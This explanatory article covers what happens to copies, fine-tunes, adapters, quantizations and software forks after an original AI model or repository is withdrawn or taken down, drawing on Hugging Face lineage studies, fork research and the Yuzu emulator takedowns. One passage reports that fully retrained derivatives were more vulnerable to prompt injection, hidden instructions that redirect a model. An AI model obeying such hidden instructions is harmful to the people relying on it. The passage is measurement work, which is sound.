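# How copies and modified versions of AI models and code spread after the originals are taken down

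## What is a derivative, and what does a takedown remove?

People download AI models from the internet, change them and publish the results, as programmers have done with code for decades. If the original later disappears from its host site, the copies and modified versions usually stay where they are. How many stay, who can still find them and what state they are in depend on how each copy was made and who removed what.

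### Weights and the four kinds of derivative

A trained model consists mostly of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and the model uses to turn an input into an output. Weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has the files can run and alter the model. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights. The term is looser than open source, because many developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code. People publish and download open-weight models on model hubs. The main hub, Hugging Face, held 2.9 million model repositories (pages and the files behind them) in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (2026), a paper about a tool for tracing where models come from.

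A derivative is a model made by changing or repackaging an existing one, called its base model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), a study of five years of downloads from Hugging Face, counts a model as a derivative if it inherits another model's weights, but not if it only shares the other model's architecture or code.

*Model Cards*, Hugging Face's guide to describing a model, lists four relations between a derivative and its base: fine-tune, adapter, quantization and merge. To illustrate all four, suppose a laboratory publishes Heron, a language model with 8 billion weights.

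A hospital trains Heron further on clinical notes and publishes the result, called a fine-tune, as Heron-Clinic. It has as many weights as Heron, with slightly different values, and it runs without Heron.

A poet wants Heron to write sonnets but cannot afford to retrain its 8 billion numbers, so the poet makes an adapter. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves Heron unchanged and trains only a small set of extra weights. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a paper on a system for training models, describes adapters as typically a small fraction of the size of their base. The resulting file, Heron-Verse, does nothing by itself. A user must either load Heron and run the adapter alongside it, or add the adapter's numbers to Heron's and save the result as a complete model.

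At 16 bits per weight, Heron takes up about 16 gigabytes, which is too much for some laptops. A redistributor (an account that repackages other people's models) rounds each weight to 4 bits, which shrinks the file to about 4 gigabytes, and uploads it as Heron-4bit. This quantization behaves much like Heron, but nobody can recover the exact original from it, because the rounding can't be reversed. Hugging Face suggests that publishers put quantized versions in a separate repository, so these versions tend to have their own pages.

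Finally, a hobbyist averages the weights of Heron-Clinic and a second fine-tune, Heron-Law, number by number, and calls the merge Heron-Counsel. Its parents are Heron-Clinic and Heron-Law, and Heron is its grandparent through both. This chain of parents and children is called the model's lineage.

The hub's information about these relations comes mainly from what uploaders declare. A model's description, called its model card, has an optional "base_model" field where the uploader can name the parent, or several parents for a merge. The hub's software then infers which of the four relations applies, unless the uploader states it. *modelDNA* describes this arrangement as resting on the honour system.

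### Forks, mirrors and hashes

The vocabulary for code is simpler. A code repository holds a program's files and the history of changes to them. On GitHub, a site that hosts repositories, any user can fork a public repository, which creates a separate repository that starts as a copy. GitHub's guide *Forks* calls the source of the copy the upstream repository. GitHub records the upstream, its forks and the forks of those forks as a fork network. If a programmer downloads the code and later uploads it as a new project, GitHub does not record that project as part of the network, even if the two projects are identical.

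A mirror is an unchanged copy at another address or under another account. A fork starts as a mirror and stops being one at its first change. The difference matters because software can recognise a mirror with near certainty by its file hash, which the US standards agency NIST defines as a short number that a program computes from a file's entire contents. NIST also notes that identical files have the same hash, while changing a single bit produces a completely different one. If a hub keeps the hash of Heron's weight file after removing the file, it can detect the same file under any new name. The check would miss Heron-4bit and Heron-Clinic, whose files have different contents throughout, and it would miss Heron itself if someone changed one byte before uploading it again.

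### Four ways to lose access

If the laboratory removes Heron itself, for whatever reason, that is a withdrawal. In a takedown, the host removes it, sometimes to enforce its own rules about what users may publish and sometimes because an outsider demands it.

The most common formal demand is a copyright notice, and the United States has a fixed procedure for handling one. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) protects a host from paying damages for what its users upload, provided that the host cooperates with copyright owners. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the steps. The owner sends a notice identifying the work and where the infringing material is, and the host promptly removes the material and tells the uploader. An uploader who thinks the removal was a mistake may send a counter-notice under penalty of perjury. The host must then restore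 the material after ten to fourteen business days, unless the owner reports having gone to court. Compliance is voluntary, but a host that does not comply loses the protection from damages.

A takedown notice identifies a specific location, so a copy elsewhere generally requires another notice. The U.S. Copyright Office gives this as one of two main reasons why owners see their work reappear on a site after a takedown. The other is a counter-notice. Under GitHub's *DMCA takedown policy*, for example, disabling a repository does not automatically disable its forks.

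Gating can look like removal to someone without permission, but the files are still there. Hugging Face lets a model's author require people to request access before downloading it. To get a Llama model, according to Meta's *Hugging Face* guide, a user fills in some details, accepts the licence and waits up to a few days for a review. Other authors ask only for a username and an email address. In data from Longpre and colleagues, gated models accounted for about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. A publisher can also gate a model that used to be open. New users then need permission to download it, but people who already have the files are unaffected.

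### One removal, step by step

If the laboratory withdraws Heron from Hugging Face, the page, model card and download link disappear. Old links stop working, and programs can no longer download Heron from the hub by name.

A takedown does not remove files that people have already downloaded. The hub's standard download software stores every file it fetches in a cache, by default in the user's home directory. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* explains that the software never clears this cache automatically, so users must delete old files themselves. If a user downloads a corrected version of a faulty file, the software keeps the faulty one too. Some organisations also copy whole repositories onto networks without an internet connection. Cloudera's *Downloading Model Repositories for an air-gapped environment*, a manual page from a data-management company, gives administrators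 the commands for doing so. Later changes on the hub do not affect these copies.

The withdrawal also doesn't affect mirrors, or any derivative that contains a full set of weights. Heron-Clinic, Heron-4bit and Heron-Counsel each have their own page, their own files and an owner other than the laboratory, and none of them needs Heron's page to run. Quantized copies are especially important because they are the version many users run. Longpre and colleagues found that quantized models rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025 (in a sample of the most popular models), and that three accounts which repackage models for easier use together had more than 22% of recent downloads. Many users would therefore not notice for some time that the developer's own page was gone.

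The adapter, Heron-Verse, is still on its page, but a newcomer who downloads it has no base model to attach it to. It still works for people who kept Heron or can find a mirror. A quantized copy of Heron may work too. *Miles v0.1* reports a working setup for one large model in which the software trains the adapter at 16-bit precision and runs it on an 8-bit copy of the base. So the redistributor who made Heron-4bit may have unintentionally kept the poet's adapter usable.

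Services that run Heron also keep working at first, because they have already loaded the weights, but some could fail when they next restart. Some software packages don't include the weights and download them from the hub every time they start. Hugging Face offers packages of this kind to Dell customers. A service built that way would fail after the withdrawal unless its operator had kept a copy of the weights and changed the settings to use it. Longpre and colleagues noticed a related dependence in vLLM, a program for running language models, whose automated tests download a small model called OPT-125M. Hardly anyone uses OPT-125M for anything else, but withdrawing a model like that could break a good deal of software.

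### Why publication is hard to reverse

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, concludes that "a wholesale rollback of all existing copies" is impossible once a model's weights are public. Anyone can download the weights, and neither the developer nor the hub controls the machines they end up on. When GitHub or Hugging Face takes a model down, some people still have trouble finding a copy, which is a significant barrier to many casual users with bad intentions. Motivated people can get one if somebody has stored the model or uploaded it elsewhere.

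Releasing a model is irreversible only if someone copies it before it is withdrawn. A model that nobody downloaded by then is gone, and an obscure one with a dozen downloads may be gone for all practical purposes. Irreversibility is therefore close to certain for a popular model and much less likely for the many models that few people ever look at.

When a developer serves a model only through a website or a programming interface, the weights stay on machines the developer controls, so it can switch the model off or correct it for every user at once. Publishers of open weights can issue a correction but cannot make anyone install it. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the interface without handing over the weights, and such a derivative lasts only as long as the company is willing to run it. A theft or leak could put a closed model in the same position as Heron, although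 Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025.

### Existence, findability and maintenance

Whether the withdrawal of Heron "worked" is really three questions, and the answers can differ.

One outcome of a takedown is whether any copies still exist. This is the hardest outcome for a takedown to change, because a single cached file counts as a copy. It is also hard to measure. Researchers can count public mirrors and derivatives but not copies in home directories or closed networks, so any count is a minimum.

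Another is whether people can find the copies. If the hospital named Heron as the base model in Heron-Clinic's model card, the name survives there because the card belongs to the hospital's repository, and a search for Heron may turn up Heron-Clinic. *TensorDex* (2026), a paper on storing models compactly, examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on Hugging Face in March 2026 and found information about the model's family on only 25.8% of them. Among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% still had none. Some links can be recovered from other places. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) reconstructed family ties on Hugging Face using the tags on each page, then fell back on other fields, such as the base model's name in an adapter's configuration. Missing family information hinders both users looking for a replacement and moderators who want to remove the whole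 family.

The last question is whether anyone maintains the remaining copies. Even unchanged weights need maintenance, because the software that runs them changes, file formats fall out of use, and people discover faults. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, including its vulnerabilities to attack. After the withdrawal, the laboratory will not release a repaired Heron. The redistributor might convert Heron-4bit to a newer format, which takes little work, but is much less likely to retrain it. With code, it is easy to mistake a repository that is still online for a project that is still maintained. When the owner of a public repository deletes it, GitHub makes an active fork the new upstream of the network, but that fork's owner may never work on the code again.

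## How do model families grow and change?

Researchers reconstruct the family trees of AI models mainly from the "base_model" field, which Hugging Face turns into a tag on the model's page. A program can read every page and trace each model back through its ancestors to a root, which is a model with no declared parent. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, did this for the 1.86 million models that were public on the hub in mid-2025.

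Most models have no recorded parent or derivative. *A First Look at Model Supply Chain* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.82 million models collected in June 2025 and about 0.54 million links between them. Only 31% of the models had a parent or derivative on record, but those models received 88% of all downloads. The newest large dataset, in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, covers 2.56 million models up to February 2026 and has usable parent information for 750,495. In it, adapters (270,177) outnumber full fine-tunes (243,502), quantizations (124,908) and merges (14,455).

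Totals like these are hard to compare across studies, so proportions within a single dataset are safer to use. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts 3.02 million links, more than five times as many as Chen and colleagues, though its July 2025 snapshot is about the same size as theirs. Chen and colleagues' count is probably somewhat low, because they give the same figure for links as for derived models even though every merged model has at least two parents.

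### Broad trees and deep trees

Laufer and colleagues counted 147 models over five generations in the family of IBM's Granite 3.1, a language model. The family consists of IBM's base model and 146 derivatives, many of them by outside developers. Eighteen of these derive directly from the base model, thirteen as quantizations and five as fine-tunes. The other 128 all descend from two of the five fine-tunes.

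The thirteen quantizations without derivatives are typical. In *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025) found that 99.4% of quantized models have no derivatives, presumably because people who want to train a model further start from the more precise weights. They also found that more than 96% of computer-vision models were one step from the root of their family tree, compared with 55% of language models. Over 5% of language models were at least five steps away. They suggest that vision developers tend to move on to the newest base model, while language developers keep refining the models they have.

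The longest chain that Chen and colleagues found has 40 steps. It starts at Command R, a language model from the company Cohere, and ends at a model called "command-r-1-layer", so someone was apparently removing one layer at a time. The average chain has six steps, but a typical model is less deep than that, because a chain is a route through the tree and a merge with several parents creates several routes to everything below it. Merges are only 2.4% of derived models, but they are the most common operation in 48.5% of chains.

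The shape of a family is easier to see from the share of descendants that come directly from the root. Chen and colleagues list the sizes of the largest families and, separately, the ten models with the most direct children. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B are not among those ten, so each has at most 3,997 direct children, the number for the tenth model.

| Root | Models in family | Direct children | Share of descendants one step from root |
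|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B (language) | 32,554 | 32,497 | 99.8% |
| FLUX.1-dev (images) | 32,325 | 32,173 | 99.5% |
| DistilBERT (language) | 9,510 | 9,205 | 97% |
| Mistral 7B (language) | 11,187 | under 4,000 | under 36% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (language) | 13,725 | under 4,000 | under 30% |

So the contrast between vision and language is only a tendency. The largest language family in June 2025 was almost completely flat.

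Large families also tend to stop growing. Laufer and colleagues plotted when the members of the ten largest families were created and found S-shaped curves, in which families grew slowly at first, then rapidly, and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues' weekly counts show families at different points on such a curve. Between March and July 2025, the FLUX.1-dev family grew from 22,725 models to 32,796, while the Qwen1.5-0.5B family gained just 25.

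Popularity is short-lived too. In *What do we know about Hugging Face?*, Jones, Jiang and colleagues (2024) compared lists of the thousand most downloaded models at four dates from June 2022 to April 2024 and found that about half the list changed from one date to the next. In all, 2,535 models appeared on the lists, compared with 1,127 packages on the equivalent lists for NPM, a registry of JavaScript code. So if a family stops growing after its developer withdraws the root model, the withdrawal may not be the reason.

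### Why siblings look alike

Laufer and colleagues also measured how closely relatives resemble each other. They compared the models' descriptions, and in particular the metadata, a structured block of text listing a model's task, languages, licence, software library and other tags. For each model they built a list of numbers, v, with one number per term. Each number is the count of the term in that model's metadata, multiplied by the inverse of the share of all models that have the term, so a rare tag counts for more than a common one. The similarity of models i and j is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

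(vᵢ · vⱼ) / (|vᵢ| |vⱼ|)

The similarity score equals 1 if the two lists have identical proportions and 0 if the models have no terms in common. The comparison covered only fine-tunes. A single parent with 500 children produces 124,750 sibling pairs, so the researchers sampled the pairs.

Models in the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. More surprisingly, two siblings resembled each other more than either resembled their parent.

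If derivatives changed at random, siblings would resemble their parent more than they resemble each other. Suppose a parent has ten tags and each child replaces two of them at random. Each child still shares eight tags with the parent, but the siblings share only about 6.4 with each other (10 × 0.8 × 0.8), because they have usually replaced different ones. If both children instead replace the same two tags in the same way, they still share eight with the parent but share all ten with each other. So for siblings to be closer to each other than to their parent, derivatives must change a good deal in one generation, and mostly in the same direction.

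Some of this pattern may be an artefact of how the hub works. Siblings have a tag naming their parent, which the parent doesn't have, and many uploaders use the same training software, which fills in pages in the same way. The researchers repeated the analysis with two other measures of similarity and with the text of model cards, and the general pattern held. The parent tag is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though shared software could still account for much of the pattern.

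The software used to make derivative models clearly affects their documentation. In pairs where both models have a card, the parent's is on average about twice as long as the child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Laufer and colleagues saw such phrases only in fine-tunes and adapters, and attribute them to the tools people use to make those models.

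The listed languages change as well. A large base model often lists many, while its derivatives list one or a few, most often English. Among models that list any language, more than 75% include English, and Chinese comes second with 4.4%. Laufer and colleagues found no comparable drift towards Chinese, even though Chinese developers were releasing more and more models. (Declared licences drift too, usually towards fewer restrictions.)

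These are all changes in what uploaders write. If a developer fine-tunes a multilingual model on English data and lists only English, the new model may still produce decent French. A shorter card gives the next developer less information about what the model can do and where it came from, but it doesn't make the model worse.

Chen and colleagues did test behaviour, on a much smaller scale, by running 75 pairs of popular parents and fine-tunes through standard tests. One test covered prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will process. For the 19 derivatives whose makers had retrained all the weights on labelled examples, the attack's success rate rose by a median of 22 percentage points. For 16 adapters and similar light fine-tunes, the median change was zero. Most of the eight merges had results close to one parent's instead of halfway between.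 These samples are small and come from the most downloaded models, but they suggest that how a derivative was made is a better guide to its behaviour than its page is.

### Who downloads the descendants

Horwitz and colleagues found that, for half of the models with any derivatives, the descendants' combined downloads exceed the model's own. They propose measuring a model's influence by adding the two together. They describe the total as the downloads a model "causally affected", which is too strong, since some users would have picked another model if this one had not existed. Still, the download count on a developer's page can leave out most of the use of its work.

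Other figures, however, suggest that downloads are concentrated among models early in a chain. Chen and colleagues divided each chain into three equal parts and found that models in the first part averaged 469,382 downloads, against 1,029 in the last. Longpre and colleagues hand-labelled 2,875 of the most popular models, which together account for about half of all downloads, and found that 7% of downloads went to models that had gone through two or more rounds of derivation.

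The results are compatible because they measure different things. Horwitz and colleagues weight every parent equally, regardless of its downloads, while total downloads depend mostly on a few very popular models near the top of their trees. Many developers could therefore withdraw a model without affecting most of the use of its family, but a randomly chosen user is probably not running a model five generations removed from the original. The 7% may be too low for the hub as a whole, since long chains of derivation would be easiest to miss among obscure models.

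### What deleting a root does

Deleted source models are common enough to leave gaps in maps of model families. Of the 33,870 source models that Horwitz and colleagues identified, 1,612, or nearly 5%, were gone. The missing model with the most references was Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, with 3,038 references to a page that no longer existed. Because its derivatives still referred to it by name, the researchers could add it back to their map by hand. They add that existing methods for recovering a model's weights from before fine-tuning could also restore the files.

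Chen and colleagues tracked deletions in 17 weekly snapshots from March to July 2025. In an average week, 27,311 models appeared on the hub and 6,190 disappeared. Most of the deleted models had no relatives, but 127 a week had derivatives, and their removal left 528 downstream models "untraceable". The term refers to the record of a model's ancestry, and an untraceable model may still run perfectly well.

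A full fine-tune can run without its base model, but an adapter can't. In one layer of a model, the weights form a grid, W, and the layer multiplies its input x by that grid. A full fine-tune stores a complete new grid, W′, and computes W′x, so it no longer needs W. A LoRA adapter stores two narrow grids, B and A, whose product is the change to W, and the software computes Wx + BAx. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter with grids 16 numbers wide holds only about 131,000 because it leaves W out. Adapters make up about 41% of the derivatives on the February 2026 map.

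FLUX.1-dev is the root of a broad, shallow family in which nearly all descendants are direct children. Horwitz and colleagues found that developers who build on FLUX overwhelmingly make adapters, which need the base model to run. If FLUX.1-dev disappeared, a newcomer could download tens of thousands of these adapters but run almost none of them. One complete mirror of the base would make the whole collection usable again. A host could also easily remove the family, because nearly every member lists FLUX.1-dev as its parent and a single search would find them.

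Deleting Llama 3.1 8B, the root of a deep family, would have less effect on use, because at least 70% of its descendants name another model as their parent, and that model would still be available. Even an adapter would keep working if it was trained on one of the fine-tunes, because it needs that fine-tune rather than the original. To remove the whole family, a host would have to follow the parent links one generation at a time. If a model partway down had already been deleted, its parent tag would be gone too, and its descendants would look like a separate family.

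A model family's structure can depend more on fine-tunes than on the root model. If IBM deleted its Granite base, eighteen models would lose their declared parent, but if the two productive fine-tunes disappeared, 128 descendants would lose their recorded connection to IBM.

Merges also make it harder to remove a whole family. On the February 2026 map, 43.7% of all linked models belong to one connected group, which includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5-7B. These separate base models are connected only through later models with parents in more than one family. A rule against everything connected to a banned model could therefore remove almost half of the linked models on the hub. A workable rule would have to cover only the banned model's descendants and specify how much of a banned parent a merge may contain.

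Removing a root could also affect what people build next. *Identifying Disruptive Models* looks at models that have both a parent and derivatives, and counts the new models that appear in the 90 days after each one's release. X is the number that build on the model but not on its parent, Z the number that build on the parent but not on the model, and Y the number that build on both. The index is

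(X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

and runs from −1, where everyone stays with the parent, to 1, where everyone switches. Across 29,286 models the average was −0.53, with a large cluster near −1. Developers mostly keep returning to the older model, so its withdrawal would remove their usual starting point.

The index partly measures size, though. If a famous parent attracts 1,000 derivatives in 90 days and a successful child attracts 10, the child scores −0.98, however good it is. The result also comes from a period when most of the parents were still available, so we can't infer from it whether developers who lost access to a parent would look for a mirror, build on a fine-tune or move to another family.

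### What the maps leave out

The largest gap in the parent tags comes from derivatives that don't declare a parent. Chen and colleagues checked 378 popular text-generation models by hand. Of the 177 that declared a parent, 172 did so correctly (97% precision). Another 79 were derivatives but declared no parent, so the tags covered only 69% of the real derivatives. Google's Gemma 2B chat model was among those with no link to its base model.

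Coverage is probably worse among obscure models. In the March 2026 data from *TensorDex*, more than 88% of models below the 40th percentile of downloads have no family information. Some models without a declared parent are originals rather than hidden derivatives, including 122 of the 201 such models in Chen and colleagues' sample. Researchers can recover some missing links by comparing weights, but the family sizes above count only declared links, so they are best read as minimums.

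The links also define a family more narrowly than most people would. Laufer and colleagues treat the 0.5-billion and 1.8-billion-weight versions of Qwen1.5 as two separate roots, and nothing on the hub links Qwen2 to Qwen3. A developer that withdrew a whole product line might delete the roots of several trees at once. *Model Maps* (2026) instead traces the ancestry of 15 model families by hand from their developers' technical reports. This method can capture dependencies that the tags miss, but it's far too slow for millions of models.

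These studies also provide little information about deleted models. The S-shaped curves come from a single snapshot, so they show when the surviving members of a family appeared but omit any removed before the snapshot was taken. Longpre and colleagues likewise included only models that were still public when they collected their data. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) has a newer dataset of parent and child models, but the dataset groups deleted models with private ones and those without a configuration file, so it is of little use for studying removal.

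None of these studies follows a family before and after its root disappears. Chen and colleagues' weekly snapshots come closest, but they record which links broke, not whether the root's users found a mirror, switched to a derivative or gave up on the family.

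## What does research on software forks say about which copies last?

Software engineers studied copied programs before anyone studied model families, and some of their research compares how long the original and the copy each stayed active. They divide forks by purpose. A programmer makes a social fork to work on a change, usually to offer it back to the original project. A hard fork continues as a separate project, often with its own name, developers and users. Both kinds usually begin with the same button on GitHub, so nobody can tell from a new fork's page which kind it will become.

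Hard forks are rare. Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, searched the 47 million forks on GitHub in June 2019 and found 15,306 hard forks, about one in 3,000. The vast majority of the 47 million showed no activity after they were created, and some people use the fork button only as a bookmark. If a deleted program leaves behind a thousand forks, nearly all are probably old snapshots that nobody works on.

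### How long hard forks last

For *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, Robles and González-Barahona (2012) searched English Wikipedia for software forks in August 2011, checked 1,500 pages by hand and identified 220 projects that had split off from another. They counted a project as discontinued if its latest release or code change was before mid-2010.

A study of 220 forks found through Wikipedia reports outcomes for 218, of which 160 (73%) were still active. The open-source specialist David Wheeler had expected most forks to fail, because announcing a fork is easy and keeping one going is hard work. The sample probably overstates survival, since forks that fail early are unlikely to get into Wikipedia. Of the 220 forks, 44 took over a project whose developers had stopped or seemed about to, and all 44 count as survivors. The sample includes no failed rescue attempts, though some must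 have occurred in those years.

Zhou and colleagues used a program to find both famous and obscure hard forks. It first selected forks with at least one sign of independence, such as a new name, contributions from outsiders or more than a year of activity. It then discarded student coursework, forks that had sent much of their work back to the original, and forks with fewer than three stars (which users give to projects that interest them). The researchers checked 300 of the remaining forks by hand and judged 14 to be mistakes.

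| Outcome | Forks on Wikipedia, 2011 | Hard forks on GitHub, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Both projects stayed active | 43.6% | 5.1% |
| Fork outlasted the original | 29.8% | 51.3% |
| Fork stopped first | 13.8% | 40.8% |
| Neither stayed active | 8.7% | 2.7% |
| Fork merged back, or other | 4.1% | – |

The GitHub column regroups the counts in the paper's table. It compares lifespans, so a fork in the second row may have outlasted its original before stopping too. The paper's text gives a higher figure for the first row, but the slides by Zhou and colleagues report 779 cases, or 5%, which matches the table.

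On GitHub, a hard fork had roughly even odds of outlasting its original, and the two rarely both thrived. The projects listed on Wikipedia were probably popular enough to support two groups of developers, but most projects are not.

Both studies look at why people start forks, but neither tests what makes a fork survive. In the Wikipedia sample, the most common reason was technical (27%), typically a feature that the original's developers would not accept, followed by the end of the original project (20%). More than half of the 18 maintainers interviewed by Zhou and colleagues said their project had begun as a social fork. They had offered changes, got no answer or a refusal, and carried on alone. These people were already working on the code, whereas someone who copies a repository because it may soon disappear wants to preserve it, which doesn't require writing any code.

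The closest case to a removal in these studies is a fork of a project that was already inactive. Zhou and colleagues found 1,052 such forks, of which 632 (60%) stayed active for more than two quarters. Two quarters is a short time, and the count excludes forks that never attracted any interest, so 60% overstates how often rescue attempts succeed in general.

The GitHub data doesn't include takedowns, because the researchers kept only pairs in which both the fork and the original were still on the site. Nobody updates the dead projects in their sample, but anyone can still read their code and old discussions. Someone who takes over after a takedown has less to work with. Robles and González-Barahona point out that a copy made with Git, the software most programmers use to track changes, includes the complete history of the code but not the bug reports or mailing lists.

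Losing future fixes from the original matters less than one might expect, because only about 16% of the hard forks on GitHub ever exchanged code with their original. Several maintainers said in interviews that they would like to do so. John Businge and colleagues also found, in a separate study reviewed in Wilson's *Reuse and Maintenance Among Divergent Forks* (2023), that related projects mostly develop separately after they split.

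### Copies that GitHub has no record of

Zhou and colleagues relied on GitHub's own record of who forked what. *Forking Without Clicking* (Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli, 2020) compared that record with two ways of recognising a fork from its contents.

The first method checks for a shared commit, which is a saved state of a project. Git labels each commit with a hash that depends on the files and on everything that came before. If two repositories contain the same commit, they share some history, whatever their names and wherever they are. The second method checks for a shared root directory, meaning that the complete set of files in one repository was at some point identical to the complete set in the other. This works even if somebody has deleted the history.

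Suppose Ana publishes a program called Lantern on GitHub, and four people copy it.

| Copy | Method | GitHub's record | Shared commit | Shared directory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's | Presses the fork button | Found | Found | Found |
| Chloe's | Downloads Lantern with Git and uploads it as a new project | Missed | Found | Found |
| Dev's | Uploads the files without their history | Missed | Missed | Found |
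| Ella's | Edits one file, then uploads without the history | Missed | Missed | Missed |

If GitHub receives a complaint about Lantern and follows its own record, it removes Ana's and Ben's repositories. Chloe's stays online, though it is just as complete as Ben's. None of the three methods finds Ella's, because of a single edit. GitHub could find it by comparing individual files, but that search would also turn up many unrelated projects that contain the same files because they use the same libraries.

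Copies like Chloe's are common. Pietri and colleagues examined 41.4 million non-empty GitHub repositories and counted how many belonged to a family of forks. They found 18.5 million using GitHub's own record, 20.1 million using shared commits, and 25.3 million using shared directories. GitHub's record therefore misses between 1.6 and 6.8 million repositories, or 3.8% to 16% of all those examined. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (Di Cosmo and Zacchiroli, 2023) gives these percentages as shares of forks, which understates the gap. The correct shares of forks are about 8% when forks are identified by shared commits and 27% when they are identified by shared directories.

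The higher figure may include some false matches, since unrelated projects that start from the same template also share a root directory. Following chains of matches is even riskier, because Lantern may share a commit with a second project, and the second with a third, while Lantern and the third have nothing in common. When the researchers joined all such links, the largest group based on shared directories was 157 times the size of the largest group in GitHub's record. A host that deleted everything connected to Lantern in this way could remove many unrelated projects.

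GitHub also can't remove copies on other sites. Bhattacharjee, Nath and colleagues (2020), in *An Exploratory Study to Find Motives Behind Cross-platform Forks*, searched a large archive of public code for forks of ten popular GitHub projects, including Bitcoin and TensorFlow. They found 81,357, of which 179 were on GitLab, a rival host. They inspected 100 of the GitLab copies by hand and found that almost 70% were personal copies that nobody was developing. They give only one example of continued work, a copy of the text editor Vim whose owner had added GitLab's automatic testing. Many of the copies used a GitLab feature that checks the original for changes every five minutes, so they could be almost up to date if the original disappeared.

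The count of 179 is a minimum, because the search was incomplete even on GitHub, where it found only 27,908 of TensorFlow's 79,400 forks. All ten projects were also still available on GitHub, so people had little reason to go elsewhere. People do move when they have a reason. GitLab reported a spike in imported projects in 2018, when Microsoft bought GitHub.

### What became of Yuzu's successors

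Yuzu was an emulator, a program that imitated the Nintendo Switch so people could play its games on other machines. Nintendo sued its developers in February 2024, and they settled a little over a week later, according to TorrentFreak's *Nintendo DMCA Notice Wipes Out 8,535 Yuzu Repos, Mig Switch Also Targeted*. The company behind Yuzu, Tropic Haze, agreed to pay $2.4 million, and work on the program ended.

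Forks of the Switch emulator Yuzu were still online in May 2024, when Nintendo sent GitHub a single notice and GitHub removed 8,535 repositories. GitHub processed the whole fork network partly because it contained over 100 repositories, according to Kotaku's *Nintendo Goes After 8,535 Switch Emulator Backups In Mass Takedown*. At the average rate that Zhou and colleagues found, a network of 8,535 repositories would contain about three hard forks. Yuzu probably had more, because it was famous and its developers had just been forced to quit, but most of the repositories were surely idle copies.

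Several successors were active enough for Nintendo to pursue them two years later. Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo wipes out 400 more Switch emulator repositories on GitHub* reports that in February 2026 Nintendo asked GitHub to remove the remaining copies of Yuzu and at least twelve other emulators. The targets included Suyu, Citron and Eden, which all descend from Yuzu. MMOHuts' *Nintendo hits more Switch emulators on GitHub with DMCA takedown notices* quotes an Eden developer as saying that the notice had hit the repository for finished releases, and that users might have to download future versions elsewhere.

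Suyu lasted until September 2026. In August, Nintendo filed seven notices in one day and GitHub removed 401 repositories, including Suyu's entire network of 311, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Nintendo just went nuclear on Switch emulators (again)*. About a month later, the project released version 0.04 and closed, according to Harper (2026) in *Popular Switch Gaming Emulator Hits Native PC Speeds In Final Update*. Harper calls this version the best-performing Switch emulator yet. The timing suggests that the takedown contributed to the closure, but doesn't prove it. The team still managed to finish a release after losing every repository in its GitHub network.

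In November 2026, after four more takedown notices, GitHub removed about 217 Switch-related repositories, including 71 belonging to a Yuzu fork called Citron Neo, according to Parker (2026) in *Nintendo's Latest Volley Of DMCA Takedowns Wipes Over 200 Nintendo Switch Projects*. The removal alone doesn't show whether Citron Neo's developers have stopped.

Eden is still growing and now has a derivative of its own. GenerationAmiga's *Nintendo Switch emulation on PS5 is taking shape with ProsperoEden* (2026) describes an early version for Sony's PlayStation 5 that already runs some games. *Эмулятор Eden скоро получит поддержку игр с Nintendo Switch 2*, from the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru, reports that Eden will soon support games for the newer Switch 2.

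Development of Yuzu's code has continued for more than two and a half years since the company that started it shut down, passing through several projects, at least one of which has closed. Robles and González-Barahona found similarly that projects in their sample that had forked once tended to fork again, with less reason needed each time. Ryujinx, a Switch emulator with separate origins, has also persisted. Its developer gave up in late 2024, and one notice naming nine repositories led GitHub to remove 4,238 in early 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Easily Kills 4,238 Switch Emu Repos on Yuzu Lawsuit Anniversary*. Ryujinx was back on Nintendo's list a year later.

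The drop from 8,535 repositories for Yuzu to 311 for Suyu and 71 for Citron Neo is harder to interpret. Fewer people may be copying these programs now, or they may be copying them somewhere other than GitHub.

An ordinary hard fork doesn't face this kind of pressure. When a project splits over a missing feature, the original's developers rarely try to shut the fork down. In its August notices, Nintendo objects that these emulators need unauthorised copies of its cryptographic keys to run games. A successor can't avoid that complaint by changing its name or rewriting part of the code. The survival rates from GitHub are therefore probably too high to apply to a program whose opponent keeps looking for it.

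Yuzu also shows that the number of copies is a poor guide to a program's future. Someone who kept the last version from early 2024 should still be able to play the games it supported then. But playing newer games, or fixing a fault that appears after a graphics driver changes, takes a programmer who understands the emulator. TorrentFreak noted at the time that writing an emulator takes very specific skills, and that so few people have them that developers would find it hard to stay anonymous. The lawsuit stopped the people with those skills from working on Yuzu, which probably did more damage than the removal of thousands of idle forks.

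### How far this applies to models

The findings about idle copies and incomplete records carry over to models quite well. Most models on Hugging Face have no recorded derivatives, just as most forks have no activity. Hugging Face's records of which models derive from which are probably less complete than GitHub's, since GitHub automatically records a fork when someone presses the fork button, while Hugging Face relies mainly on uploaders, who often leave out the parent model. Software also has an equivalent of the adapter. Robles and González-Barahona distinguish forks from mods, which are add-ons, most familiar from computer games, that only work for people who have the original program.

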